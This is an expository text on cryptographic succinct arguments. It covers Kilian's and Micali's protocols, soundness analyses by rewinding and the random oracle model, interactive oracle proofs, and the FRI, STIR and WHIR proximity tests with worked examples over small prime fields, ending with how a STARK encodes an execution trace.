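Opening one position in a string of n symbols takes only log₂ n hashes. Christ and colleagues proved that no scheme can do fundamentally better if it is built from an ideal hash function alone and its verifier uses no randomness of its own. Nodes with more than two children make the tree shallower, but the number of hash evaluations must still grow with the logarithm of the length. Schemes that use algebraic structure can make the verifier's work independent of the length, but hashing is often faster in practice. In one benchmark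 that Christ and colleagues cite, for a list of 1,024 entries, checking a Merkle path was 400 times faster than checking an opening in an algebraic scheme.

### Kilian's four messages

Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, set out the protocol as four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a collision-resistant family and sends it to the prover.
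2. The prover turns its witness into a PCP, builds a Merkle tree over the string and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins that the PCP verifier would toss and sends them.
4. The prover works out which positions these coins select, and sends the symbols at those positions with their authentication paths.

The verifier accepts if every path leads to the root and the PCP verifier would accept the symbols.

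For a PCP of 2^40 symbols and 32-byte hashes, one path has 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Opening 100 positions takes about 128 kilobytes, plus the symbols. If each symbol is one bit, the whole string would take 137 gigabytes, about a million times as much. Doubling the string's length would add one hash to each path, or 3.2 kilobytes in all. The prover can save some space because paths overlap near the root. Sent separately, the 100 paths would include 600 hashes from the six levels just below the root, which have only 126 nodes.

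The security of 100 queries depends on the PCP. If the PCP reads three bits per check and has a soundness error of one half, 100 queries allow 33 checks, which reduce the error to 2^-33. Reducing it to 2^-40 takes 120 queries and about 154 kilobytes.

The prover still has to write out the whole PCP and compute about a trillion hashes to build the tree. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* that nobody uses Kilian's protocol in practice, because known PCPs require astronomical resources.

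### Rebuilding the committed string

The PCP theorem limits what a prover can achieve with one fixed string. A 32-byte root is far too short to contain such a string, so in principle many strings could share the same root. The security proof therefore has to show that any prover with a good chance of success behaves almost as if it had fixed a single string. Kilian gave only an informal analysis. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) gives the tightest known bounds, and the argument below follows that paper.

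In the proof, we treat the prover as a program that we can stop and restart, a technique called *rewinding*. We run the program until it has sent the root, and save its memory. We then send it random coins and record the symbols it opens. Next, we restore the saved memory, send fresh coins and record again. Each run with valid paths reveals a few symbols, and after N runs we have filled in most of a string.

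Now send the prover one more set of random coins, and use the same coins to check the rebuilt string. If the prover passes and the string fails, one of two things must have happened:

- The prover opened some position to a different symbol than before. The two openings then contain a collision.
- The prover opened a position that had not come up in any of the N runs. If a position comes up in a single run with probability δ, the chance that it is missing from N runs and then appears is δ(1 − δ)^N. This is at most 1/N, whatever δ is. Adding over all ℓ positions of the string gives at most ℓ/N.

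We finished rebuilding the string before choosing the last coins. If the claim is false, the string therefore passes with probability at most ε_PCP, the soundness error of the PCP. Adding everything up gives

soundness error of the protocol ≤ ε_PCP + ε_hash + ℓ/N,

where ε_hash is the probability that an attacker with about N times the prover's running time can open one position in two ways. Only the proof rewinds the prover. The verifier in Kilian's protocol has no such power, although some AI oversight protocols of 2026 do grant it.

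For many PCPs, one can compute a witness from any string that convinces the verifier often enough. Rewinding then shows that a successful prover must in effect have a witness. Cryptographers call a protocol with this property an *argument of knowledge*. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI systems, uses Kilian's protocol as an argument of knowledge.

With ℓ = 2^40, rewinding needs N = 2^80 runs to make the last term 2^-40, so the bound is useful only if the hash function resists attackers that work 2^80 times as long as the prover. A different reduction in the same paper needs far fewer runs. It replaces N with a factor of about log₂(q/ε), where q is the number of queries and ε is the error that the analysis tolerates. For 100 queries and an error of 2^-40, this factor is about 47. However, the attacker's time then includes roughly ℓ runs of the PCP verifier, and the hash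 function must resist attackers whose running time is limited only on average and may occasionally be much longer.

Chiesa and colleagues also explain why better bounds are hard to find. They construct a PCP and a commitment scheme for which Kilian's protocol is at least as hard to analyse as Schnorr's identification scheme. Schnorr's scheme is a much simpler protocol in which a user proves knowledge of a secret exponent. Cryptographers have studied it since 1989 without settling exactly how secure it is.

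### Provers with quantum computers

A quantum computer threatens the hash function, and it also breaks the security proof, which relies on saving the prover's memory and questioning the prover again from that point. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so we cannot save a quantum prover's memory. Reading the prover's answer is a measurement, which may damage the state so badly that the prover cannot answer again.

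Earlier techniques could record only a fixed number of answers. By a lemma of Unruh, a prover that succeeds with probability ε gives k successful answers in a row with probability at least about ε^(2k−1). If the prover succeeds half the time, this bound is 2^-39 for 20 answers. Rebuilding a PCP takes at least on the order of ℓ/q answers.

Chiesa and colleagues solved the problem in 2021, almost three decades after Kilian's protocol appeared. After each answer, their procedure repairs the prover's damaged state until the prover is about as likely to succeed as it was before. The security proof needs only this, so the procedure does not have to restore the original state. The hash function must have a stronger property than collision resistance, called *collapsing*. Roughly, a prover that holds a quantum superposition of several valid answers must be unable to detect whether someone has measured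 which answer it is. Such functions exist if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added. Kilian's protocol needs no other change. The 2024 work on quantum rewinding extends the security proof to protocols in which the prover commits to a new string in each of several rounds.

### Micali's single message

Kilian's protocol needs a verifier who is present and sends fresh coins. A transcript of the conversation will not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the coins in advance. After choosing the hash function, however, the verifier contributes nothing except random coins. Micali's construction gets these from a hash:

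1. The prover builds the PCP and its Merkle tree and computes the root.
2. It hashes the claim together with the root, and uses the output as the coins of the PCP verifier.
3. It outputs the root, the symbols at the selected positions and their authentication paths.

Anyone can check this single message by recomputing the hash to get the positions, then running Kilian's final checks. A succinct argument with only one message is called a *SNARG* (succinct non-interactive argument).

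The prover cannot know the positions before it computes the root, because they depend on the root. If it could, it would invent symbols for those positions, fill the rest of the string with anything and always succeed. Changing even one symbol changes the root, and the hash then selects a new and unpredictable set of positions. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used the same idea in 1986 to turn an interactive identification protocol into a digital signature. Replacing a verifier's random challenges with hashes of the conversation so far is now called the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*.

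Micali also extended the range of claims, so that every computation has a short certificate that its result is correct. Kilian's prover starts with a witness for a claim in NP, and that witness may be very hard to find. In Micali's system, the claim is that a given program, run on a given input, produces a given output after t steps. The prover runs the program and uses the record of the run as the witness, so its total work is polynomial in t. The verifier's work is polynomial in log t, the length of the claim and the security parameter.

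As with any argument, the guarantee rests on false certificates being too hard to find, so the verifier's confidence depends on a belief about how the certificate was produced. Micali imagines finding the bits of a valid certificate in a pattern of sand on a beach. Even this would be good evidence, because a few billion years of wind and waves would be unlikely to produce a false one.

### The random oracle model

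Proving Micali's construction secure requires more than collision resistance. The outputs of the hash that selects the positions must also behave like fair coin flips, even when the prover chooses the inputs carefully. Micali therefore analysed the construction in the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with an ideal one. The model picks an output uniformly at random for every input and keeps it fixed, and the only way to learn an output is to query the oracle. A cheating prover may have unlimited computing power, and the analysis limits only the number t of queries it makes.

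The random oracle model makes rewinding unnecessary. To build a Merkle tree, the prover has to send the oracle every pair of values it hashes, so an observer can read the committed string from the list of queries. This gives much better bounds, even for Kilian's protocol. Suppose the string has 2^40 symbols, the hash has 256 bits and is as hard to attack as an ideal one, and the prover works for 2^60 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the random oracle analysis adds about 2^-136 to the soundness error of the PCP. The formula in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* for the proof with N runs adds about 2^-19, although no known attack exploits the difference. Reducing that term to 2^-40 would take a hash of about 320 bits.

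In practice, designers replace the oracle with a real function such as SHA-256 and assume that the construction stays secure. Unlike a random oracle, a real function has a short description, which a prover can use. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, note that with certain commitment schemes Micali's construction is unsound whichever hash function selects the positions. They also construct a version without a random oracle, assuming that Learning with Errors is hard and that a more powerful kind of commitment exists. Later attacks on other Fiat–Shamir proofs exploited the same difference between a random oracle and a real function.

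### Retrying offline

Removing the verifier's coins also removes a limit on the number of attempts. In Kilian's protocol, a cheating prover has to start a new conversation for each attempt, and the verifier sees every failure. With a soundness error of 2^-40, the prover needs about a trillion attempts on average to succeed, which would take about 35,000 years at one attempt per second.

A cheating prover can attack Micali's construction in private. It builds a string, derives the positions from the root and checks whether the PCP verifier would accept. If not, it changes one symbol and tries again. Each new root takes only about 40 hashes, because the other hashes in the tree stay the same. If the PCP verifier's error is 2^-40, a prover that tries 2^60 roots will find about 2^20, or a million, that work, and it needs to publish only one.

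If the prover can make t attempts, its chance of success is at most t × ε_PCP. To keep this at or below 2^-40 for t = 2^60, the PCP needs an error of at most 2^-100. The prover may also succeed by attacking the hash function, so Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, allow half of the total error ε for each kind of attack. ε_PCP must then be at most ε/(2t), which is 2^-101 here. With the three-query PCP from above, Micali's construction needs 303 queries and about 388 kilobytes of paths, compared with 120 queries and 154 kilobytes for the interactive protocol at the same final error.

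### How much damage a collision does

Until Chiesa and Yogev's work, the best bound on the soundness error of Micali's construction was t × ε_PCP + 4t²/2^λ. The second term covers the probability that the prover finds any collision, or any input that hashes to a value it was aiming for. The earlier analysis assumed that a prover who does either has won.

In a careless implementation, a single hash collision can let a prover prove anything. Suppose that each leaf of the tree contains one bit, padded to a fixed length. A prover that finds a collision between a padded 0 and a padded 1 can use it at every leaf, and so can open any position to either bit. The remedy is to include the position in the tree in every input to the hash function, so that a collision found for one position doesn't work at any other.

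With this remedy, a single collision lets the prover commit to two strings at once, which at most doubles its chance of passing. Finding a collision is so unlikely that this helps the prover little.

The prover can also work backwards. It invents many roots, learns which positions each would select, builds a string that gives acceptable answers for as many of those roots as possible, and hopes that the string's tree connects to one of them. Chiesa and Yogev bounded every mixture of such strategies by analysing a game in which the prover has a limited budget of collisions and of successful matches between a tree and an invented root.

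For a PCP of ℓ bits, Chiesa and Yogev's bound replaces 4t²/2^λ with at most 12ℓt/2^λ, provided that λ is at least 2 log₂ t + 6. They also describe attacks that come close to this bound, so it can't be improved much. For an error of 2^-128 against 2^128 queries, with a PCP of 2^30 bits, the old formula requires a hash output of 387 bits and the new one 291. Using slightly sharper formulas, they calculate that the whole proof shrinks from 675 to 496 kilobytes, if a PCP of that length with three queries and an error of one half is available.

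Every such PCP takes too much computation to produce, so practical systems apply the BCS transformation, a generalisation of Micali's construction, to interactive oracle proofs. *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*, by Chiesa and Yogev, showed that any succinct argument secure in that model can be converted into an interactive oracle proof of similar efficiency, so such arguments cannot avoid these proofs. The paper also derived lower bounds on the number of hashes a verifier must compute, but for problems in NP these bounds assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have been unsupported since October 2026. The limit that Christ and colleagues proved for Merkle trees needs no such assumption, but it applies only to the commitment, not the whole argument.

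## Interactive oracle proofs and the FRI test

Kilian's and Micali's arguments start from a complete PCP, and every known PCP takes the prover too much work to write. Most of that work is wasted because the verifier reads only a few positions. A prover that knew which parts the verifier needed could leave out the rest, but it must not learn this until it has fixed the parts on which the check depends. An *interactive oracle proof*, or IOP, makes this possible by having the prover send its proof in instalments.

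### Proof strings in several rounds

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner defined the interactive oracle proof (IOP) in *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016). In each round, the verifier sends a short message and the prover replies with a long proof string. The verifier can read any position of that string, in the same round or later. After the last round, it accepts or rejects. An IOP's efficiency depends on the number of rounds, the total length of the strings and the number of queries, which are the positions the verifier reads.

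A PCP is an IOP with a single proof string, and an ordinary interactive proof is an IOP whose verifier reads every message in full. Extra rounds improve efficiency but do not extend the range of claims that can be proved. IOPs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly NEXP, as PCPs do.

In most of the protocols below, the verifier sends only random values and reads nothing until the prover has sent its last string. Cryptographers call such a protocol *public-coin*.

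Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum independently arrived at the same model in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (2020, first version 2016) and named it "probabilistically checkable interactive proofs". They wanted to check long computations without any cryptographic assumption. Their prover splits a run of kT steps into k runs of T steps by sending the k − 1 states in between. Checking all k pieces separately saves no work, and checking only a few gives a cheating prover a good chance of success. They designed a way to check all the pieces together with much less work, which requires that the verifier of each piece read only a few bits of the conversation. Repeating this step extends the method to longer and longer runs.

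The PCP theorem also has a counterpart for interactive proofs. *A PCP Theorem for Interactive Proofs and Applications*, by Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev, shows how to convert any k-round interactive proof into a k-round IOP whose verifier reads only a constant number of bits from each message, including the verifier's own messages.

### What the extra rounds save

Composition illustrates how an IOP shortens the proof. In a PCP, the prover finishes the whole string before the outer verifier tosses its coins, so it has to write an inner proof for every possible outcome. In an IOP, the prover first sends the outer string. The verifier then tosses its coins and announces the result, and the prover writes only the inner proof for that result. Announcing the result is safe because the prover can no longer change the outer string. With 20 coin tosses and inner proofs of 1,000 symbols, the inner part shrinks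 from about a billion symbols to 1,000.

*Short Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Query Complexity, via Composition and Sumcheck* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to build an IOP for proving that a logical circuit has a satisfying input. The IOP has three rounds, a constant number of queries and a total length proportional to the number of gates. PCPs with a constant number of queries were longer by several logarithmic factors, and the only PCPs of linear length needed a number of queries that grew as a power of the circuit's size.

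For practical sizes, the most demanding part was the proximity test for Reed–Solomon codes. In *Improved concrete efficiency and security analysis of Reed-Solomon PCPPs*, Ben-Sasson, Ben-Tov and colleagues (2016) calculated how much the prover must write and the verifier must read for a message of 2^30 field elements, about a billion, encoded at rate 1/8. With a single written proof, the prover has to produce 2^38 elements, 256 for each element of the message. The verifier has to read about 310,000 of them to have an even chance of rejecting a string that differs from every codeword in 7/24 of its positions.

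Adding rounds made the proof about eight times shorter. The number of queries fell by a factor of about 1,000, but a factor of about 256 of that came from a weaker standard of security, which considered only how well the test resists two particular attacks, and only on most strings. FRI later achieved a similar reduction with proven bounds.

### From an IOP to a single message

An IOP assumes that the verifier can look up positions in strings that the prover cannot alter. The *BCS transformation*, which takes its name from the initials of Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, replaces this assumption with hashing. It turns any public-coin IOP into a single message:

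1. The prover hashes the claim to get a starting value.
2. In each round, it hashes the claim together with the current value, and uses the output as the verifier's challenge. It computes its string, builds a Merkle tree over it, and hashes the root together with the current value to get the next value.
3. After the last round, it hashes the claim with the final value to find out which positions the verifier would read.
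4. It outputs all the roots, the final value, the symbols at those positions and their authentication paths.

The chain of values fixes the order of the rounds, because changing an early string changes every later challenge. The method amounts to Micali's construction when the IOP has a single string, and to the Fiat–Shamir transformation when applied to an ordinary interactive proof.

Retrying offline is far more dangerous when a protocol has several rounds. Suppose a cheating prover needs a lucky challenge in each of ten rounds, and each has probability 1 in 1,000. In a live conversation, it succeeds with probability 10^-30. After the transformation, it can try about 1,000 versions of its first string until the hash gives it a lucky challenge, keep that string, and do the same for each later round, which takes about 10,000 attempts in all.

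Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner call this a *state restoration* attack: the prover may return the verifier to any earlier point in the conversation and continue with fresh randomness. They prove that a prover making m hash queries succeeds with probability at most that of the best state restoration attack with m rounds in total, plus a term of order m²/2^λ for a hash of λ bits.

A protocol can have a small soundness error in live conversations and still be vulnerable to such attacks. If a protocol has k rounds and soundness error s, the general bound on the chance of success for a prover that plays b rounds is s multiplied by the number of ways to choose k + 1 items out of b. For ten rounds and b = 2^60, that factor is about 2^635. Some protocols reach the bound.

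Designers therefore prove a stronger property called *round-by-round soundness*. *WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) does this for a recent proximity test. The proof classifies each unfinished conversation as doomed or hopeful. A conversation about a false claim starts out doomed, and the verifier rejects if it is still doomed at the end. Whatever the prover sends, the next random challenge turns a doomed conversation into a hopeful one with probability at most ε. A prover that tries t challenges then succeeds with probability at most about tε. In the ten-round example, ε is 1/1,000, which correctly shows that the protocol is weak.

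### Folding a polynomial in half

Suppose the prover sends n values and claims that they come from a polynomial of degree below d. The verifier must check whether this holds for at least nearly all of the values. Any d points lie on some polynomial of degree below d, so without further help the verifier cannot detect a false claim until it has read more than d values. For the record of a million-step computation, it would have to read over a million values.

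Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*, published in its final form in 2018, introduced a test that needs only a logarithmic number of queries. Its short name is FRI, and it resembles the fast Fourier transform, the standard method for converting between a polynomial's coefficients and its values. Both work by splitting a polynomial into its even and odd powers:

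f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²)

For example, 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ equals (1 + 3x²) + x(2 + 4x²), so e(y) = 1 + 3y and o(y) = 2 + 4y. Both parts have about half the degree of f. The verifier sends a random field element α, and the prover combines the two parts into a new polynomial, the *fold*:

g(y) = e(y) + α · o(y)

The prover then sends the values of g at the squares of the original points. If the set of points contains −x whenever it contains x, there are half as many squares as points. The string's length and the degree bound both halve, so the rate stays the same.

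To allow repeated halving, designers choose points that form a group under multiplication whose size is a power of two. In a field of prime size p, such a group of size 2^k exists exactly when 2^k divides p − 1. *Codes on any Cayley Graph have an Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity* (2025) describes this dependence on small factors as a restriction of FRI. The prime 17 works because 17 − 1 = 2^4. The Goldilocks prime, 2^64 − 2^32 + 1, is popular in practice and allows groups of up to 2^32 points. The original paper works mainly in fields of 2^m elements, where a different map replaces squaring.

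The verifier can compute any value of the fold from just two values of f, because e(x²) is (f(x) + f(−x))/2 and o(x²) is (f(x) − f(−x))/(2x). Equivalently, the fold's value at x² is the height at α of the straight line through the points (x, f(x)) and (−x, f(−x)).

FRI has two phases. In the *commit phase*, the verifier sends one challenge after another, and the prover answers each with the folded string. When the degree has fallen to zero, all remaining values should be equal, so the prover sends a single constant. In the *query phase*, the verifier picks a random point x in the first domain and reads the values of f at x and −x. It folds them and compares the result with the next string's value at x². It then reads that string's value at −x², folds again, and continues until it reaches the constant.

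The queries come only after the commit phase, so the prover cannot adapt its strings to them. An honest prover always passes.

### An example modulo 17

The powers of 2 modulo 17 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 15, 13 and 9. The last four are the negatives of the first four, since 16 = −1, 15 = −2, 13 = −4 and 9 = −8. The prover states that its string of eight values comes from a polynomial of degree below 4, so the rate is 1/2. It uses f = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³, and the verifier's first challenge is 5. The fold is

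g(y) = (1 + 3y) + 5(2 + 4y) = 11 + 23y = 11 + 6y.

| x and −x | f(x) and f(−x) | y = x² | g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 16 | 10 and 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 15 | 15 and 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 and 13 | 7 and 6 | 16 | 5 |
| 8 and 9 | 13 and 16 | 13 | 4 |

To check the fold at x = 2, the verifier reads f(2) = 15 and f(−2) = 11. Half their sum is 13, and their difference divided by 2x is 4/4 = 1. The fold should therefore be 13 + 5 × 1 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. This matches the value g(4) = 1 in the prover's string.

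The second challenge is 3. The even part of g is 11 and the odd part is 6, so the next fold is 11 + 3 × 6 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17, and the prover sends this constant. The verifier that started at x = 2 also reads g(−4) = 4, the entry at 13. Half the sum of g(4) = 1 and g(−4) = 4 is 11, because 2 × 11 = 22 = 5. Their difference is −3, and dividing it by 2 × 4 = 8 gives 6, because 8 × 6 = 48 = −3. The result is 11 + 3 × 6 = 12, which matches the prover's constant. The whole check used four values and the constant.

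### Which queries notice a wrong value

Now suppose that the prover's first string has f(2) = 16 instead of 15. After the challenge 5, the correct fold of this altered string at y = 4 is 7 instead of 1. The prover can respond in two ways:

- It can send the old values of g, with g(4) = 1. Queries that start at 2 or 15 find 7 where they should find 1, and the other six starting points notice nothing.
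- It can fold the altered string correctly and send g(4) = 7. Every comparison between f and g then succeeds, but the four values of g no longer lie on a line. The pair 1 and 16 still folds to 12, while the pair 4 and 13 folds to 13. The prover can send only one constant, so four of the eight starting points lead to a mismatch.

The prover does better by keeping the old g, since the verifier then notices with probability 1/4. This probability is twice the fraction of wrong values because each query reads both members of a pair. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore measure distance in their proof by the fraction of pairs that contain a wrong value.

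The prover can also escape detection by luck. If the first challenge is 15, which equals −2 modulo 17, the verifier reads the height of the line at −2. That height is f(−2) = 11, whatever the value of f(2). The altered string then has the same fold as the original, so no query detects the change. The challenge is 15 with probability 1/17.

One wrong value matters little to a verifier, because the string is still close to a single codeword. FRI has to catch strings that are far from every codeword, such as the values of f + x⁴. The term x⁴ equals 1 at four of the eight points and −1 at the other four, so the string agrees with f + 1 at half of the points. No polynomial of degree below 4 agrees with it at more than four points, because the difference would be a polynomial of degree 4 with more than four roots.

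The new term belongs to the even part, so the fold becomes 11 + 6y + y². The next fold replaces y² with z, which takes the values 1 and −1, and gives 12 + z. This equals 13 for half of the starting points and 11 for the other half. Whichever of these values the prover sends as the constant, half of all queries fail, so t independent queries all pass with probability 2^-t.

### The soundness error

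In general, a string at distance δ from the code passes t queries with probability at most

(1 − δ)^t + 3n/|F|,

where n is the length of the first string and |F| is the number of elements in the field. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved this for distances up to a limit that depends on the rate, and how far researchers could raise that limit later became a contested question.

The first part of the formula covers the queries, and no better analysis could lower it. A cheating prover can find the codeword nearest to its string and use that codeword for every later fold. A query then fails only if it starts at a pair on which the string and the codeword differ.

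The second part bounds the number of lucky challenges. If f is farther than 2δ from the code, at most one challenge in the field can bring the fold within δ. To see why, suppose two challenges α and β both produce folds within distance δ of codewords. Each fold matches its codeword on at least a fraction 1 − δ of positions, so both match on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ. At those positions, e + αo and e + βo both agree with low-degree polynomials, and solving the two equations for e and o shows that e and o do too. Combining e and o then gives a low-degree polynomial that agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of its points, so f is within 2δ of the code.

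This argument loses a factor of two in each round. Over 24 folds, the loss would reduce a distance of one half to about one in 33 million. Earlier tests had a similar loss, which limited them to about log log n rounds. For distances up to half the minimum distance of the code, Ben-Sasson and colleagues removed the loss by allowing more lucky challenges. In each round, their bound on the probability of a lucky challenge is the length of the current string divided by |F|. The string shrinks with every fold, so the sum of these bounds over all rounds stays within the 3n/|F| in the formula.

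A cheating prover can send a string that differs from the true fold, but the comparison between the old and new strings fails wherever it differs. Unless the challenge happens to favor the prover, the fraction of failed comparisons plus the new string's distance from the code is at least the old string's distance, so the prover can move errors between rounds but not remove them.

For a string at distance 1/2, 128 queries reduce the first part of the formula to 2^-128. Only a larger field, not more queries, can make a lucky challenge less likely. With n = 2^33, the field needs about 2^163 elements to reduce the second part to 2^-128. The Goldilocks field has only about 2^64, but programmers can keep the data in that field, where arithmetic is fast, and draw the challenges from a larger field that contains it. Arnon and colleagues do this with an extension of about 2^192 elements for their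 target of 128 bits of security.

### What the test costs

For a code of rate 1/8, the FRI prover performs fewer than 6n arithmetic operations, and the strings it sends after the first have fewer than n/3 elements in total. In one run of the query phase, the verifier reads 2 log₂ n values and performs at most 21 log₂ n operations. For the codeword of 2^33 elements in the calculation from 2016, it reads 66 values and performs at most 693 operations.

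Each run provably rejects a string at distance 7/24 with probability at least 0.156. Five runs therefore give the verifier a better than even chance of rejecting, and they read 330 values instead of 310,000. This again reduces the queries by a factor of about 1,000, but now without restricting the attacks a prover may use. The prover writes about 11 billion elements, including the codeword, instead of 275 billion.

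These figures are for a version that folds by four in each step, which halves the number of rounds compared with folding by two, without increasing the number of values the verifier reads. Folding by a larger factor also shortens the Merkle paths. Suppose the first string has 2^25 values of a polynomial of degree below 2^24, and each leaf of a tree contains all the values that fold into one. Folding by two takes 24 rounds, and the paths for one query contain 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 hashes. Folding by 16 takes six rounds and 66 hashes, though the verifier reads 16 values in each round instead of two. With 32-byte hashes and 24-byte field elements, one query takes about 4.4 kilobytes when folding by 16, compared with 10.8 when folding by two.

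### Fewer queries with STIR and WHIR

Because the rate never changes in FRI, testing the last and shortest strings takes as many queries as testing the first. *STIR*, by Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, lowers the rate each round. It divides the degree by the folding factor, as FRI does, but only halves the number of points at which the prover evaluates the polynomial, while FRI divides that number by the folding factor too. At a lower rate, a string can be farther from every codeword, and each query is then more likely to find an error.

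Take the same polynomial of degree below 2^24, folded by 16 in each round. If the strings are at distance 1 − √ρ from the code, where ρ is the rate, t queries leave an error of ρ^(t/2). The numbers of queries needed for an error of 2^-128 in each round are:

| Round | Rate in FRI | Queries | Rate in STIR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/2 | 256 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/16 | 64 |
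| 3 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/128 | 37 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/1,024 | 26 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/8,192 | 20 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 256 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| Total | | 1,536 | | 419 |

For λ bits of security and degree d, the number of queries grows as λ log d in FRI and as log d + λ log log d in STIR.

The longer strings make it harder to compare one round with the next. In FRI, every value of the new string is the fold of particular values in the old one, but in STIR the new string contains values at other points. The verifier therefore computes the fold at a few random points from the old string and requires the new polynomial P to take the same values there. To enforce P(z) = v, the next round tests the quotient (P(x) − v)/(x − z) instead of P. As with the rules of a computation, this quotient is a polynomial only if the requirement holds.

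At larger distances, a string may be close to several codewords, and a prover could delay choosing between them. The verifier prevents this by picking a random field element, normally outside the domain, and asking for the polynomial's value there. Almost certainly, at most one of these codewords matches the answer.

WHIR reduces the rate in the same way but avoids the quotients. It expresses each required value as a weighted sum over the values of a polynomial in several variables. The verifier merges all these requirements into one with random coefficients, and the sum-check protocol carries the merged requirement into the next round. The number of queries stays the same as in STIR, but each one takes the verifier less arithmetic. In Arnon and colleagues' comparison at 128 bits of security, with an initial rate of 1/2, the costs were:

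| | FRI | STIR | WHIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2^24: size of the argument | 306 KiB | 160 KiB | 157 KiB |
| Degree 2^24: verifier's time | 3.9 ms | 3.8 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Degree 2^24: prover's time | 28 s | 36 s | 34 s |
| Degree 2^28: size of the argument | 430 KiB | 189 KiB | 178 KiB |
| Degree 2^28: verifier's time | 5.5 ms | 4.3 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Degree 2^28: prover's time | 420 s | 640 s | 660 s |

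For the larger polynomial, the provers of STIR and WHIR take more than 50% longer than the FRI prover. The WHIR figures also rely on a conjecture about distances that has since turned out to be false. When Arnon and colleagues used only the distances for which they had a proof, the argument for degree 2^24 grew about fourfold, to 621 KiB.

The proven bounds for STIR also require a large field. The formal statement in Least Authority's *STIR (blueprint)* requires the field size to grow with 2^λ and with the squares of the degree and the string length. For λ = 128 bits of security, degree 2^24 and rate 1/2, this is about 2^233 elements, up to a constant factor. The benchmarks used a field of about 2^192 elements.

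Puškin (2026), in *An Analysis of the WHIR Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity*, still counts WHIR among the tests that require the least work from the verifier. In theory, the number of queries can fall further. In Minzer and Zheng's (2025) test for polynomials in three variables, the number of queries is proportional to λ alone, as long as λ is at most (log d)²/log log d. The test needs only about log log d rounds, and the total length of its proof strings is proportional to the degree.

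## STARKs: from a program to a short proof

FRI tests whether a long string is close to the values of a low-degree polynomial. To verify that a program ran correctly, we also need to turn that statement into a claim about such polynomials. In *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity*, Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2018) built a complete system that does this and called it a STARK, short for scalable transparent argument of knowledge. *Scalable* means the prover's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the run, while the verifier's grows polylogarithmically. *Transparent* means the setup involves no secret that someone could use to forge proofs.

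Earlier systems that ran in practice had only one of these two properties. In the 2018 demonstration, the police prove that a presidential candidate's DNA profile does not appear in their forensic database, without revealing the profile or the database. The proof is shorter than the database, and checking it takes less time than searching the database would.

### The execution trace and its rules

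Suppose a program starts with 1 and 1, repeatedly adds the last two numbers, and outputs the eighth number in the sequence. Its *execution trace* is a table with one row for each step and one column for each value the program tracks. This trace needs only one column, whose rows are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. The prover claims that the output is 21.

Two kinds of rules define a correct trace. *Boundary constraints* fix the values of particular rows. In this trace, the first two rows must be 1 and the last must be 21. A *transition constraint* links neighbouring rows, and here each row from the third onwards must be the sum of the two before it.

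We do all arithmetic modulo 97 and assign each row to a power of g = 64. Since g has order 8, its powers take eight different values before repeating. If one row is at the point x, the next is at gx and the one after at g²x. Let f be the polynomial of degree at most 7 that takes the values of the trace at these points. The transition constraint requires f(g²x) − f(gx) − f(x) to be zero at the first six points.

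| Point x | 1 | 64 | 22 | 50 | 96 | 33 | 75 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, f(x) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| f(g²x) − f(gx) − f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 76 |
| The same, if the last row is 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 63 | 75 |

The last two points do not matter. From there, g²x wraps around to the start of the table, where the rule does not apply.

The prover now computes f at 32 new points, four times as many as there are rows, so the rate is 1/4. It can use the points 5 × 28^i for i from 0 to 31, which are all different because 28 has order 32. This set contains −x whenever it contains x, as FRI requires, and none of the trace points. Two different traces give polynomials that agree on at most seven of the 32 points. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the 32 values and sends its root.

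### Dividing by a vanishing polynomial

Write C(x) for f(g²x) − f(gx) − f(x). It has degree at most 7. The *vanishing polynomial* of the first six rows is

Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 64)(x − 22)(x − 50)(x − 96)(x − 33),

which has degree 6 and is zero at exactly those six points. If the trace obeys the rule, C is zero there too, so it is a multiple of Z, and the quotient has degree at most 1. For the correct trace the quotient is Q(x) = 53 + 28x.

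Suppose the prover changes the last row to report 22 instead of 21. Only one rule fails. Since 8 + 13 is not 22, C(33) is now 1 instead of 0. Every polynomial multiple of Z is zero at 33 because Z(33) = 0, so C is not a polynomial multiple of Z. Dividing C by Z gives 70 + 29x and leaves a remainder of degree 5.

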